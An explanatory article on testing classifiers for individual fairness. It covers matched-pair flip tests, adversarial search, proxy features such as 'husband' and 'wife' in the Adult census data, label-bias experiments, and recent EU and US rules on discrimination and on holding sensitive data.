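# Changing Only Shared Non-Sensitive Features When Testing Whether a Classifier Treats Similar People Alike

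## What the test compares

Fairness testing means running a decision program on chosen inputs to find out whether it discriminates. The programs are mostly classifiers, which take a record describing a person and return one of a fixed set of outcomes, such as granting or refusing a loan. Many classifiers learn their rules from past decisions, so they can also learn any prejudice in those decisions. In *Fairness Testing*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) surveyed 100 papers and found that 89% of the field's publications had come out since 2019.

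One common test compares two records that match in everything except sex, race or a similar feature. The idea predates machine learning. In a correspondence study, researchers send employers résumés that differ only in the name and compare the replies. *Training individually fair ML models with Sensitive Subspace Robustness* (Yurochkin, Bower and Sun, 2019) cites Bertrand and Mullainathan's study of racial discrimination in the labor market as the best-known case. A classifier is easier to test than an employer because a tester can run it on both records as often as needed and change nothing else.

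### A loan classifier

Take a bank whose classifier reads three features of each applicant. Two are yearly income x1 and savings x2, both in thousands of dollars. The third, a, is 0 for men and 1 for women. The classifier computes a score and approves the loan if the score is at least 100. Suppose the score is

s = 2·x1 + x2 − 10·a.

These weights are invented. A real classifier would learn its own, and people test large neural networks because nobody can tell what the weights do just by reading them.

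Here a is the sensitive feature, an input such as sex, race or age that should not decide the outcome in the task at hand. Which features are sensitive depends on the domain. Galhotra, Brun and Meliou (2017), in *Fairness Testing*, note that software built to recognize cats should discriminate between cats and dogs. Du and Chen (2025), in *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing*, assume that the tester knows the sensitive features before starting. Every other input is non-sensitive. Income stays non-sensitive even if men in the bank's data earn more than women, and even if it serves as a proxy, meaning a program can partly recover the sensitive feature from it.

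A matched pair is two records with identical non-sensitive features and different sensitive features. A man with an income of 50 and savings of 20 has the record (50, 20, 0), and its partner is (50, 20, 1). If the bank also recorded race in five categories, each record would have nine partners.

The flip test changes only the sensitive feature of a record and checks whether the outcome changes. The man in our example scores 120 and his partner scores 110, so the bank approves both and the record passes. In Du and Chen's example of a failure, their classifier predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Changing the person's age from 23 to 33, while keeping relationship, type of employer and occupation fixed, changes the prediction from no to yes.

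A discriminatory pair is a matched pair whose two members receive different outcomes. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021) call it a "discriminatory sample pair" in *Automatic Fairness Testing of Neural Classifiers through Adversarial Sampling*, and Huang, Hong and Yu (2025) call it an "unfairness witness" in *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models*. In both papers, the two members differ in at least one sensitive feature and no non-sensitive feature, and the classifier gives them different labels.

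### Two rules for treating people alike

Individual fairness is the principle that a classifier should treat similar people similarly. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, gave it a mathematical form. Their classifier M assigns each person a probability for each outcome, and it is fair if, for every two people x and y,

D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y).

The distance d(x, y) measures how different two people are for the purpose of the task, and D measures how different their outcome probabilities are. If two loan applicants are 0.1 apart under d, and D is the absolute difference in their chances of approval, those chances may differ by at most ten percentage points.

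The test result then depends on the distance d. For our bank, somebody has to decide how many dollars of savings make up for $1,000 less in income, and defend the answer. Dwork and colleagues wanted the distance to be public, and imagined that a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organization might propose it. They also considered access to such a distance one of the most challenging aspects of their framework. Eight years later, Yurochkin and colleagues wrote that people had dismissed individual fairness as impractical because many tasks have no widely accepted distance.

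Simple formulas don't fully solve this. The survey *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) gives a hiring example that divides the difference between two candidates' experience by the largest difference in the dataset. Adding one candidate with forty years of experience may make all the others count as more similar to each other, although nothing about them has changed.

Galhotra and colleagues proposed a narrower rule: software is fair with respect to a feature if changing that feature alone never changes the output, whatever the other inputs are. No distance between people comes into it. Two records either share their non-sensitive features or they don't. Galhotra and colleagues present this as an advantage over the rule of Dwork and colleagues, which needs an expert to build the distance, and it probably does much to explain why later testing tools start from the narrower version. There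 is another convenience. The tester doesn't have to know which applicants deserve a loan, because the check is only whether two outputs agree. (A distance does return, this time between outputs, when the program produces something richer than yes or no. For a ranked list of hotels, someone has to decide how large a difference counts.)

The narrower rule is a special case of the wider one, in which d is 0 for the two members of a matched pair and 1 for any other two people. Since a difference in probabilities can't exceed 1, the inequality then forbids only unequal treatment within a matched pair. Testers who use the narrower rule therefore give up any limit on how differently the bank treats a man who earns $50,000 and a woman who earns $50,100. The rule also leaves out any relationship between the sensitive feature and the non-sensitive ones, which Chen and colleagues list as its main disadvantage.

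Galhotra and colleagues built a tool, Themis, to measure how often a program breaks their rule. The user supplies the program and a description of valid inputs. Themis draws a record at random, runs the program on it, and then runs the program on records that differ only in the sensitive features, until an output changes or the alternatives run out. The share of drawn records for which an output changed is the causal discrimination score. After a minimum number of records, sampling stops once the margin of error

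z·√(p(1 − p)/r)

falls below a limit that the user sets, where p is the share so far, r is the number of records drawn, and z depends on the confidence level. At 99% confidence and a margin of five percentage points, this takes about 660 records at worst. These are random draws from all possible applications, though. A bank that wants a figure for its own customers has to supply a profile of them.

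The tool found discrimination that comparing group averages would have missed. Galhotra and colleagues ran it on 20 programs that predicted income or credit, 12 of which used methods meant to prevent discrimination. One of the 12, a decision tree designed to be fair with respect to gender, gave men and women favorable predictions at rates only 0.52 percentage points apart. Yet changing gender alone altered its output for 11.27% of records. Group rates can be close despite such discrimination because a program may favor men in some records and women in others, and these opposite errors cancel.

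### The difference within a pair and the difference a perturbation makes

The man in our example passed the flip test, even though the formula takes ten points from women. Those ten points matter only for applicants whose scores are close to 100. A tester who can't see the formula has to find those applicants, and testers borrowed a tool for doing so from research on image recognition.

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a model fail. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, showed that a barely visible change to an image could make a network misclassify it. They found such changes by maximizing the network's prediction error. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, described the changes as "small but intentionally worst-case", which distinguishes them from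 random noise. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) uses the term in the same sense. Its example is a panda picture that a network labels correctly until a well-crafted change, too slight for a person to notice, makes the network name the wrong animal.

Fairness testers had to adapt two parts of this. Any change to a loan form is visible, so they define a "small" change as something like a few thousand dollars or one step in a category. They also look for a disagreement between the two members of a matched pair, whether or not the original applicant's label is wrong.

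Suppose the search settles on lowering savings by 15, and the tester makes that change to both members of the pair:

| | Original record | Savings lowered by 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Man | (50, 20, 0): score 120, approved | (50, 5, 0): score 105, approved |
| Woman | (50, 20, 1): score 110, approved | (50, 5, 1): score 95, refused |

Down each column, only sex differs. Along each row, only savings differ, and by the same amount in both rows. These two differences are easy to confuse because papers often speak of perturbing only non-sensitive features, which can sound as if the sensitive feature never varies. For instance, *MAFT* (2024), which presents a testing method for neural networks, defines a perturbation as a function that acts on A ∖ P, the set of all attributes minus the protected ones. Sex is outside that set, so a perturbation can't change it, but it still differs between the two members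 of the pair.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Perturbation Effects on Accuracy and Fairness among Similar Individuals*, restrict their search to changing the same non-sensitive features in both members of a pair, because the pair must still match afterwards. In the right-hand column, the man and the woman have the same income and savings, so only sex can account for the refusal if the classifier always returns the same answer for the same record. If the tester had lowered only the woman's savings, the outcomes would also have differed, but the tester could not have said whether sex or savings was responsible.

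The same pattern holds with more features. Du and Chen start from the records {0, 7, 4, 5, 1} and {1, 7, 4, 5, 1}, where the first entry is sensitive, and move to {0, 2, 8, 5, 3} and {1, 2, 8, 5, 3}. Three of the four non-sensitive entries change, identically in both records, while the sensitive entry stays the same. Huang and colleagues build this restriction into the model under test. They join two copies of the network and feed both the same non-sensitive inputs, so no search can give the two records different non-sensitive values. They also point out that, in any such search, one discriminatory pair shows that the classifier breaks the rule, but only an exhaustive search that finds none shows that it keeps the rule.

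### Four designs

A tester can vary the sensitive feature, the non-sensitive features, or both, and the meaning of a change in outcome depends on which the tester varies.

| What the tester varies | Question the design answers |
|---|---|
| The sensitive feature only | Does this feature, by itself, change the outcome for this record? |
| Non-sensitive features only | Can a small change to this record change its outcome? |
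| Both, within a tolerance | Do people whom a chosen distance counts as close receive similar outcomes? |
| The sensitive feature and whatever it influences | Would the outcome have been the same if this person had belonged to another group, with everything that follows from that? |

The search in the loan example combines the top two rows. It changes the savings of both applicants, then uses a flip test to check for discrimination at the new values.

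Yurochkin and colleagues vary both kinds of feature within a tolerance. They search for comparable records on which the model does badly, and they limit the distance the search can cover. This approach covers cases that matched pairs leave out, such as the man and woman whose incomes differ by $100. But the result is only as reliable as the distance measure. Castiglione, Wu and colleagues (2022) warn in *fAux* that, with some distances, such a test may flag a model for differences it had legitimate reasons to act on. The design in the last row needs a causal model of which features influence which, and Castiglione and colleagues note that such models are rarely available.

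Varying only the non-sensitive features measures whether a classifier's decisions are stable. This test deserves more attention because its failures look so much like the ones a fairness tester is looking for. Suppose a bank ignores sex and approves anyone for whom 2 × income + savings is at least 100. A man with an income of 45 and savings of 12 scores 102. If his savings are lowered by 4, he scores 98 and the bank refuses him, so the adversarial search has succeeded. A woman with the same finances would have received the same two decisions. Any bank that approves some applicants and refuses others needs a cutoff, and small changes will always be able to flip the decision for people close to it.

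If a bank's classifier approves every man and refuses every woman, changing an applicant's income or savings never alters the outcome. The classifier is therefore perfectly stable, but it fails the flip test on every record.

Real models fall between these two banks and show the same mismatch. *RobustFair* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2023) sorts predictions by whether they are accurate and whether they are the same for everyone in the matched set. Stability tests look for inaccurate predictions, so they miss a prediction that is right for the applicant but different for the applicant's partner, while fairness tests miss predictions that are equally wrong for both.

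Li and colleagues measured how often a search could produce accuracy failures and fairness failures in seven models. For a plain multilayer network, the search caused accuracy failures on 98.6% of records and fairness failures on 25.4%. For a Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, the figures were 92.0% and 52.3%. A tester who measured only accuracy failures would therefore have ranked the Transformer above the multilayer network, even though it had about twice as many fairness failures. The two measures are still somewhat related, since the language model BERT had the lowest rates of both, at 26.6% and 8.6%.

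## Sorting the features: how sensitive information enters a classifier

The bank's form in the loan example had one column for sex and two for money. A real application may have dozens of columns, and some of them reveal a person's sex or race almost as reliably as a column that records it. Before building matched pairs, a tester therefore sorts the features into sensitive and non-sensitive, and marks the non-sensitive ones that are proxies for sensitive ones. A marked feature stays on the non-sensitive list. The mark is a reminder that both members of a matched pair have the same value of that feature, so comparing them can't reveal how the classifier uses it.

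### Five routes

Sensitive information enters a classifier most obviously through a dedicated column, such as *a* in the loan example. A flip test changes only that column.

Sensitive information can also enter through one revealing feature. Many fairness papers use the Adult dataset, which contains 48,842 records from the 1994 US census, to predict who earns more than $50,000. One column gives each person's relationship to the householder. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) compared that column with sex and found that all but one of the 19,716 husbands were male and all but three of the 2,331 wives were female. Surnames and postcodes are less exact proxies, but a postcode can still indicate ethnicity in a city with ethnically segregated neighborhoods.

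Features can reveal sensitive information in combination even when each reveals little by itself. Weerts and colleagues imagine a school that admitted only boys until it became coeducational. Neither attending the school nor being over a certain age establishes someone's sex, since the school now has many female graduates. But every graduate old enough to have finished before the change is male. A set of features like this is a complex proxy, while a single revealing feature is a simple proxy.

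Sensitive information can also enter through free text. A résumé may contain the word "women's" in the name of a club or college, and an applicant's writing style may give subtler hints.

Finally, a neural network can extract sensitive information that nobody entered as a feature. An image network computes its own intermediate features, called a representation, from the pixels. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) trained a network to predict patients' sex from chest X-rays, with an AUC of 0.998. (AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random member of one group than to a random member of the other, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) The tester has no column to mark as sensitive in such cases. Software can highlight the pixels that most affect a network's output, but Weerts and colleagues point out that highlighting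 a face doesn't show whether the network is responding to skin color or to something else about the face.

### Why deleting the sensitive column leaves the other routes open

Suppose the bank deletes the column for sex, adds one for relationship to the householder, and trains a new classifier on its old decisions. Those decisions took ten points from women. The new classifier can't subtract ten points for being a woman, but it can learn

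s = 2·x1 + x2 − 10·w,

where w is 1 for applicants who entered "wife" and 0 for everyone else. Wives lose the same ten points as before. The classifier also passes every flip test, since it never reads the feature that the test changes.

This can happen without anyone intending it, because training favors whatever helps reproduce the old decisions. Weerts and colleagues note that if those decisions correlate with sex, any sufficiently accurate model will reproduce the correlation.

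*On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (Sonna and Grastien, 2025) proves that whenever the known facts about a population allow a proxy, one can build two classifiers that make the same decision for every real person, even though the flip test finds bias in only one of them. The paper's example comes from a German credit dataset in which no woman is both single and borrowing for a car. In a simplified version, one rule could approve single men who want a car loan, and another could approve single people who want a car loan. The two rules agree on everyone in the dataset, but the flip test finds bias only in the rule that includes sex.

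To catch proxies, Sonna and Grastien look for a minimal set of an applicant's features that guarantees the decision. For one man, this set consisted of his age, savings, marital status, the duration of his last loan and the purpose of the new one. The set doesn't include sex, but everyone in the dataset who matches it is a man, so Sonna and Grastien count the decision as biased. Their definition of a proxy requires certainty, so a postcode where 95% of residents belong to one group wouldn't qualify. What counts as a proxy also depends on the facts that the tester supplies, which may be quirks of the data. For example, this dataset contains no single women who are buying cars, although single women do buy them.

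A feature that reveals sensitive information does no harm if the classifier ignores it. Weerts and colleagues therefore distinguish between proxy capacity and proxy use. Capacity is how well someone could recover the sensitive feature from the proxy, and use is how much the proxy affects the model's predictions. For a simple proxy, a tester can measure use by changing only the proxy in a record. In the bank's new classifier, for example, changing "wife" to "husband" raises the score by ten points.

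Complex proxies are harder to measure. To measure capacity, a tester can train a second model to predict the sensitive feature from all the others, preferably a model of the same type as the one under test, so that it can pick up the same kinds of pattern. To measure use, the tester has to know which combinations of values correspond to which group, and a tester who searches through many combinations will find some that seem to reveal the group only by chance.

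### Finding the most revealing part of a feature

A common way to assess a single feature is to measure how strongly it is associated with the sensitive feature. Weerts and colleagues used mutual information, which they describe as ranging from 0 for independent features to 1 for interchangeable ones. The mutual information between the relationship column and sex was only 0.271. Husbands and wives make up less than half of the records, and the other categories, such as "not in family", reveal much less about sex.

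In *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, Sharma (2026) proposes looking at the most revealing part of a feature instead. Sharma works for Upstart, a lending marketplace company that funded the research and has applied for patents on parts of the method.

The tester first divides the feature into regions. For a category such as country of birth, each value is a region. For a number such as income, a region might be one tenth of the records in order of size. The tester then calculates what share of the people in each region belong to the group in question, and compares the largest share with a threshold:

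T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ).

Here π is the group's share of all records, and B is the strength of evidence the tester requires. The formula comes from Bayes' rule. Before anyone looks at the feature, the odds that a person belongs to the group are π to 1 − π. Evidence of strength B multiplies those odds by B, giving Bπ to 1 − π, and T is the new odds written as a share.

With B = 19, the odds for a group that makes up half of the records go from 1:1 to 19:1, so T is 0.95. For a group that makes up 3% of the records, T is about 0.37. A fixed cutoff of 0.95 would be simpler, but testers would rarely find proxies for small minorities, because a region would have to multiply the odds by about 614 to count as revealing the 3% group, compared with 4.75 for a group that makes up 80%.

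The lower threshold can flag a value as a proxy for a group even when most people with that value aren't in the group. In the Adult data, 0.8% of people have "other" as their race, so T is 0.137. The test then flags Ecuador as a proxy for "other", although 73% of the people from Ecuador belong to a different group.

The size of the regions also matters. If one region holds every record, its share is π, and if each region holds one record, the largest share is always 1. Small regions also produce high shares by chance. Sharma therefore recommends using the lower end of a statistical interval and, in the Adult data, left out values with fewer than 30 records.

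To compare the test with averages, Sharma created artificial features for 10,000 records, 20% of which belonged to one group. Each feature below has a region where the group's true share is 0.826, exactly the threshold for B = 19.

| How the group's share varies | Sharma's test | Correlation | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises steadily with the feature | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.91 |
| Jumps in one tenth of the records, near the middle | 0.78 | 0.02 | 0.52 |
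| Jumps for a value that 1% of records have | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.51 |

Correlation measures whether group membership rises or falls along the whole range of a feature, so it barely registers a jump in the middle. The rare value gets lost because it's rare. About 83 of the 100 people who have it belong to the group. Among the other 9,900 people the share is 19.4%, almost the same as the overall 20%, and those people dominate any average. A flexible classifier can still single out the hundred and treat them differently. (All three of Sharma's scores are slightly below 0.826, probably because of the cautious interval, so borderline proxies would pass.)

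In the Adult data, with B = 19, the test flagged "husband" for men and "wife" for women. It also flagged private household service, where 94% of the 242 workers were women. For Asian and Pacific Islander people, it flagged several countries of birth, including the Philippines, China and India. Mutual information ranked the United States above all of these countries, although only 1% of the people born there belonged to the group.

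### Adjusting a feature instead of removing it

Lenders typically remove a feature once they identify it as a proxy, and they lose any other useful information it contains. Sharma gives the example of the length of a person's credit history, which helps predict repayment but can also reveal age. A lender could cap the number of years, which would hide who the oldest applicants are but keep some of the useful information.

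The paper's general method trains a second model to compute a correction for each record from the person's other, non-proxy features. Training penalizes large corrections and high concentrations of group members in the corrected feature. The method needs data on group membership only during training.

Sharma tried this on 2018 census survey data from California, with a classifier that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000. People listed as "some other race" made up 11.7% of the records but about 29% of those without a high-school diploma, so education was a proxy for that group.

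| Version of the education feature | Largest share of group members | AUC gained over removing the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.294 | 0.0102 |
| Adjusted by a neural network | 0.161 | 0.0079 |
| Random noise added | 0.195 | −0.0003 |
| Removed | 0.114 | 0 |

The adjusted feature kept about three quarters of the benefit, while adding enough noise to bring the concentration below 0.2 eliminated it. There was little benefit to preserve, however, since removing education altogether lowered the AUC only from 0.896 to 0.887. Education also counted as a proxy only because Sharma set B to 3. With B = 19, the threshold would have been about 0.72. On the artificial data, which were a harder trial, every feature that the test flagged at B = 19 passed after adjustment, and the strong predictors among them kept 68% to 90% of their benefit.

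A classifier that passes the test after an adjustment can still have information about the group. The test examines one feature at a time, and the correction works because the other features, when combined, already reveal something about the group. Sharma acknowledges that complex proxies remain and would leave them to separate checks that compare outcomes between groups.

### Proxies and qualifications

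Income may be a proxy for sex, and it's also a good reason to approve a loan. Calling it a proxy means that a program could infer a person's sex from it, which doesn't settle whether the program should use it.

Prince and Schwarcz, whose work Weerts and colleagues discuss, identify proxy discrimination by why a feature predicts the outcome. A car insurer, for example, might have no direct measure of how carefully people drive. If women drive more safely and more often work part time, part-time work predicts fewer claims because it stands in for sex, and using it is proxy discrimination. Hiring software, on the other hand, might rate applicants by their vocabulary. Education may enlarge people's vocabulary and also make them less religious, in which case the software would disadvantage religious applicants. Prince and Schwarcz wouldn't call this proxy discrimination, because vocabulary predicts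 qualifications through education, not religion. A tester applying their rule needs to know these causes, which are rarely clear from data alone.

Sonna and Grastien start from the qualification itself, which they call an aptitude. An aptitude is a property that matters for the task and doesn't depend on group membership. People with the same aptitude should receive the same decision, even if the evidence for it looks different in different groups. This requires a mapping from each profile in one group to its equivalent in another, and Sonna and Grastien assume that every profile has exactly one equivalent. Somebody has to write and defend that mapping, which is much the same difficulty that Dwork and colleagues had with their distance between people.

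In practice the company usually decides first. Sharma leaves B to the lender and suggests using features that reviewers have already accepted, such as credit scores, as reference points. Credit scores differ clearly between demographic groups, yet the industry has agreed to accept them. This seems somewhat circular, because if a lender chooses B to fit the features it already uses, those features will pass. Sharma also cites research by Black and colleagues on fair-lending programs, in which practitioners described green, yellow and red lists of variables and a lack of concrete guidance from regulators.

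### When proxies led to unfair outcomes

Ceccon and colleagues investigated which flaws in training data make classifiers unfair. They used seven datasets on subjects such as income, credit, crime and medical images, and withheld the sensitive feature from every classifier. To measure the combined strength of the proxies, they trained a second model to predict the sensitive feature from the remaining inputs and recorded its AUC. They then imitated prejudice by changing some of the disadvantaged group's favorable labels to unfavorable ones in the data used to develop the models, but left the test data unchanged.

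Their main measure of unfairness was the gap between two groups in how often the classifier was right about people whose true label was favorable. The table gives this gap for five of their cases.

| Data and sensitive feature | Proxy strength (AUC) | Gap with original labels | Gap with 20% of labels changed | Gap with all changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, sex | 0.998 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
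| Adult, sex | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| German credit, age | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Reoffending, race | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Employment, race | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

The X-ray data contained almost perfect information about sex, yet with the original labels the gap was only 0.01. Strong proxies caused most of their harm when the labels were also prejudiced, probably because a model can apply a prejudice to one group only if it can tell who belongs to that group. In the employment data, the model mostly couldn't tell, and the false labels made it miss more people in both groups. When Ceccon and colleagues removed the strongest proxies one by one, changing the labels had less effect.

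They propose summarizing a dataset in a data bias profile, which measures how well it represents the disadvantaged group, how prejudiced its labels seem to be, and how strong its proxies are. In a trial, the profile correctly predicted where removing a proxy would help. On the Adult data, with marital status now treated as the sensitive feature, removing the column most closely related to it greatly reduced unfairness, but on the employment data removing the closest proxy made almost no difference. Poor representation mattered less than is commonly thought, since in most of the datasets, leaving the disadvantaged group out of the training data entirely had little effect on the gap.

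These experiments compared groups rather than matched pairs, and the prejudice was artificial. Ceccon and colleagues concede that with real data it may be impossible to tell prejudiced labels from accurate records of a difference between groups. Still, for a bank that trains on its own past decisions, the combination to worry about is strong proxies and a history of unfair refusals.

### Direct and indirect discrimination

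Lawyers distinguish treating a person less favorably because of a protected characteristic, such as sex or race, from applying a seemingly neutral rule that puts a group at an unjustified disadvantage. These are called direct and indirect discrimination in the EU, and disparate treatment and disparate impact in the US. A company can defend a neutral rule by showing it is a proportionate way to reach a legitimate goal, but direct discrimination in the EU generally can't be defended this way. For instance, the EU's Court of Justice ruled against using gender to set insurance premiums, even though gender helps to predict claims.

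Using a proxy can count as direct discrimination in the EU if the proxy has an "inextricable link" to the characteristic. The Court of Justice has found such a link between pregnancy and sex, and between marriage and sexual orientation where same-sex couples can't marry. In a 1990 British case, a swimming pool gave free entry to people who had reached the state retirement age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men. Men aged 60 to 64 had to pay when women of the same age didn't, which was enough for direct discrimination.

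Weerts and colleagues conclude that courts require more than a strong statistical association. The person must be able to say that the criterion wouldn't have applied to them but for their sex or race, and the criterion must have significantly influenced the outcome. "Husband" and "wife" almost certainly meet the requirement of an inextricable link to sex. Country of birth probably doesn't meet it for ethnic origin, because the Court of Justice has refused to presume that a country has only one ethnic origin. Sharma's test flags both kinds of value, so a flag is a reason to look more closely but can't settle the legal question. Weerts and colleagues also warn that the case law is inconsistent and that passing their tests wouldn't show that a model is lawful.

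In the US, most scholars have assumed that a model avoids disparate treatment if its developers exclude protected characteristics and don't choose other features in order to harm a group. Most proxies would then fall under disparate impact, a protection that has recently become much weaker in lending. On April 22, 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published a rule that removes disparate impact from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The rule takes effect on July 21, according to the law firm Cooley's summary, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. The provision had been in the regulation since 1977, according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*.

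According to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the bureau had already stopped using disparate impact in supervision and enforcement and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination instead. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* notes that courts may or may not accept the bureau's reading of the Act. The rule covers only credit. Even in credit, Sharma writes, someone could argue that a model trained on close proxies amounts to disparate treatment, which is still prohibited under the rule.

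### Holding sensitive data in order to test

EU data protection law puts special limits on using data about race or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, union membership, genetics, biometrics used for identification, health, and sex life or sexual orientation. The list, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a*, doesn't include sex or age. A bank can therefore test for sex discrimination under the ordinary rules on personal data, but it needs a special legal basis to use data about its customers' race.

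The EU broadened that basis in July 2026. Its AI Act had allowed only providers of high-risk AI systems, which include many hiring and credit-scoring systems, to use such data to find and correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added Article 4a to the Act, which extends the permission to providers and users of all AI systems and models. The use must still be "strictly necessary". The European Commission had proposed a looser standard, but legislators restored the strict one, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The same package postponed the duties for many high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

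Article 4a lets a company use sensitive data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, can't do the job. The company must restrict access, record why it needed the data, and delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. It also can't pass the data to other parties, which may make outside audits difficult. The condition about synthetic data is probably harder to meet for a flip test, because a tester can invent applicants and assign them any race without knowing the race of real customers. It is probably easier to meet when testing whether a postcode is a proxy for race, since the tester needs to know who actually lives there.

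US lenders face a different obstacle, because the CFPB requires them to ensure fairness without collecting or using applicants' race, color, religion, national origin or sex, according to *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025). Lenders therefore often estimate race from names and addresses, and the estimates can make bias look larger or smaller than it is. In Sharma's proxy test, they tend to hide proxies. Suppose the estimate gives every group member a probability of 0.9 and everyone else 0.1. A region in which 95% of people belong to the group will then appear to have a share of 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86, which is below the threshold of 0.95. Sharma's remedy is to lower the threshold to match, but this fails for postcodes if the lender used addresses to estimate race, because the errors in the estimate then depend on the feature under test.

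## Building a matched pair from tabular records

After sorting the features, a tester builds a matched pair by copying a person's non-sensitive features and entering different values in the sensitive columns. Some of the copies describe people who can't exist, and a classifier's treatment of them may reveal little about how it treats real people.

### Listing every version of a record

Write a record as v = (x1, …, xm, a1, …, an), where each x is a non-sensitive feature and each a is a sensitive one. Let Aj be the set of values that the sensitive feature aj can take. In *RobustFair*, Li and colleagues define the set of records to compare as

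I(v) = {(x1, …, xm, a1′, …, an′) : aj′ ∈ Aj for every j}.

The set contains one record for each combination of sensitive values, all with v's non-sensitive features. It includes v itself, and any two records in it form a matched pair.

To test v, the tester runs the classifier on every member of I(v) and checks whether all the outcomes are the same. The tester doesn't need to compare every pair, because members with the same outcome as v also have the same outcome as each other. For example, ten records form 45 pairs but need only ten runs.

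The number of versions of each record is the product of the number of values each sensitive feature can take. Two sexes and five racial categories give 10 versions. If the bank also treats age as sensitive and accepts applicants from 18 to 80, the 63 possible ages bring the total to 630. Grouping the ages into nine bands reduces it to 90, the same number of versions per record as in one example in *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (Akash, Kumar and colleagues, 2025). Bands save time, but the tester has to choose one age to represent each band and can't detect unequal treatment within it.

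Testing one sensitive feature at a time is much cheaper. With single years of age, it takes 67 changed records for each applicant instead of 629. But it can miss failures. Suppose the bank's classifier takes ten points from women and twelve from members of one racial group:

s = 2·x1 + x2 − 10·a − 12·g,

where g is 1 for members of that group and 0 for everyone else. The approval threshold is still 100. These are the four versions of an applicant with an income of 50 and savings of 20:

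| | g = 0 | g = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Man | 120, approved | 108, approved |
| Woman | 110, approved | 98, refused |

If the original applicant is the man with g = 0, the classifier still approves him when only his sex or only his race is changed, but refuses him when both are changed.

Single-feature tests would find this failure if the tester started from a different member of I(v), such as the woman with g = 0. A tester can get from any member of I(v) to any other by changing one sensitive feature at a time, so if two members receive different outcomes, the outcome must change at some step. Running single-feature tests on every member of the set therefore finds every such failure, but a tester who starts only from the bank's actual customers can miss some, because those customers may include few women from a small minority.

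Li and colleagues take a different shortcut. Their search follows only v and the member of the set whose prediction error responds most strongly to changes in the inputs. The member that receives a different outcome may be one the search doesn't follow.

The full set can also show how badly a record fails. Akash and colleagues divide a classifier's score, which runs from 0 to 1, into bands of 0.05 and count how many bands the versions of one record occupy. For a network trained on the Adult income data, their search found an average of 2,245 failing records. In about four of them, the scores occupied 19 of the 20 bands, so changing only the sensitive features could move a person's predicted chance of a high income across almost the whole scale. The count doesn't identify which combination of features fares worst, so Akash and colleagues suggest repeating the analysis for each combination.

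### Female husbands

Flipping the sex of a husband in the Adult data produces a female husband, because the relationship column stays the same. According to Weerts and colleagues' counts, the original data contain four female husbands or male wives, but flipping the sex in every record would make them 45% of the records.

Both members of a matched pair must have the same relationship value, so starting from a "wife" record instead of a "husband" record only makes the man unrealistic instead of the woman. Some search methods concentrate on this column. For example, when sex is the sensitive feature in the Adult data, Du and Chen's method selects relationship as the non-sensitive feature to guide its search.

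These data contain almost no records that list a woman as "husband", so a classifier trained on them has to extrapolate when it makes a prediction for such a record. The flip test can therefore indicate discrimination that no real woman would experience, or miss discrimination against women whose records contain "wife".

In *FairLay-ML*, Yu, Carreon and colleagues (2024) tried to measure how often this happens. Their debugging tool generates test cases by changing only the sensitive feature, much as Themis does. They drew 100 cases at random from those it generated for the Adult data, with sex as the sensitive feature, and judged by hand whether each was natural. The tool let them adjust related features to make a realistic partner and compare its outcome with the result of changing sex alone.

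The plain flip indicated discrimination in 20.4% of the cases where the adjusted pair received the same outcome (false positives) and failed to detect it in 27.5% of the cases where the adjusted pair received different outcomes (false negatives).

In one false positive, the original record described a Black man who worked 80 hours a week as a cleaner and whose relationship was listed as "husband". The classifier predicted that he earned more than $50,000. When Yu and colleagues changed only his sex, the prediction fell below $50,000. When they also changed "husband" to "wife", the prediction returned to above $50,000, and the apparent discrimination disappeared.

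The paper gives only the rates, but a single set of whole numbers fits them:

| | Adjusted pair: different outcomes | Adjusted pair: same outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Plain flip: different outcomes | 37 | 10 |
| Plain flip: same outcome | 14 | 39 |

There were 47 failures with the plain flip and 51 with the adjusted pairs. A bank that reported only the total would hardly notice the difference, even though 24 of the 100 verdicts changed. Those changes would matter a great deal to someone investigating particular decisions.

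Each rate is based on about 50 cases, so sampling error alone could put the false positive rate anywhere from about 12% to 34% and the false negative rate from about 17% to 41%. Sex is also unusually closely correlated with another column in the Adult data. The verdict on the adjusted pair, treated here as the truth, depends on what Yu and colleagues considered natural.

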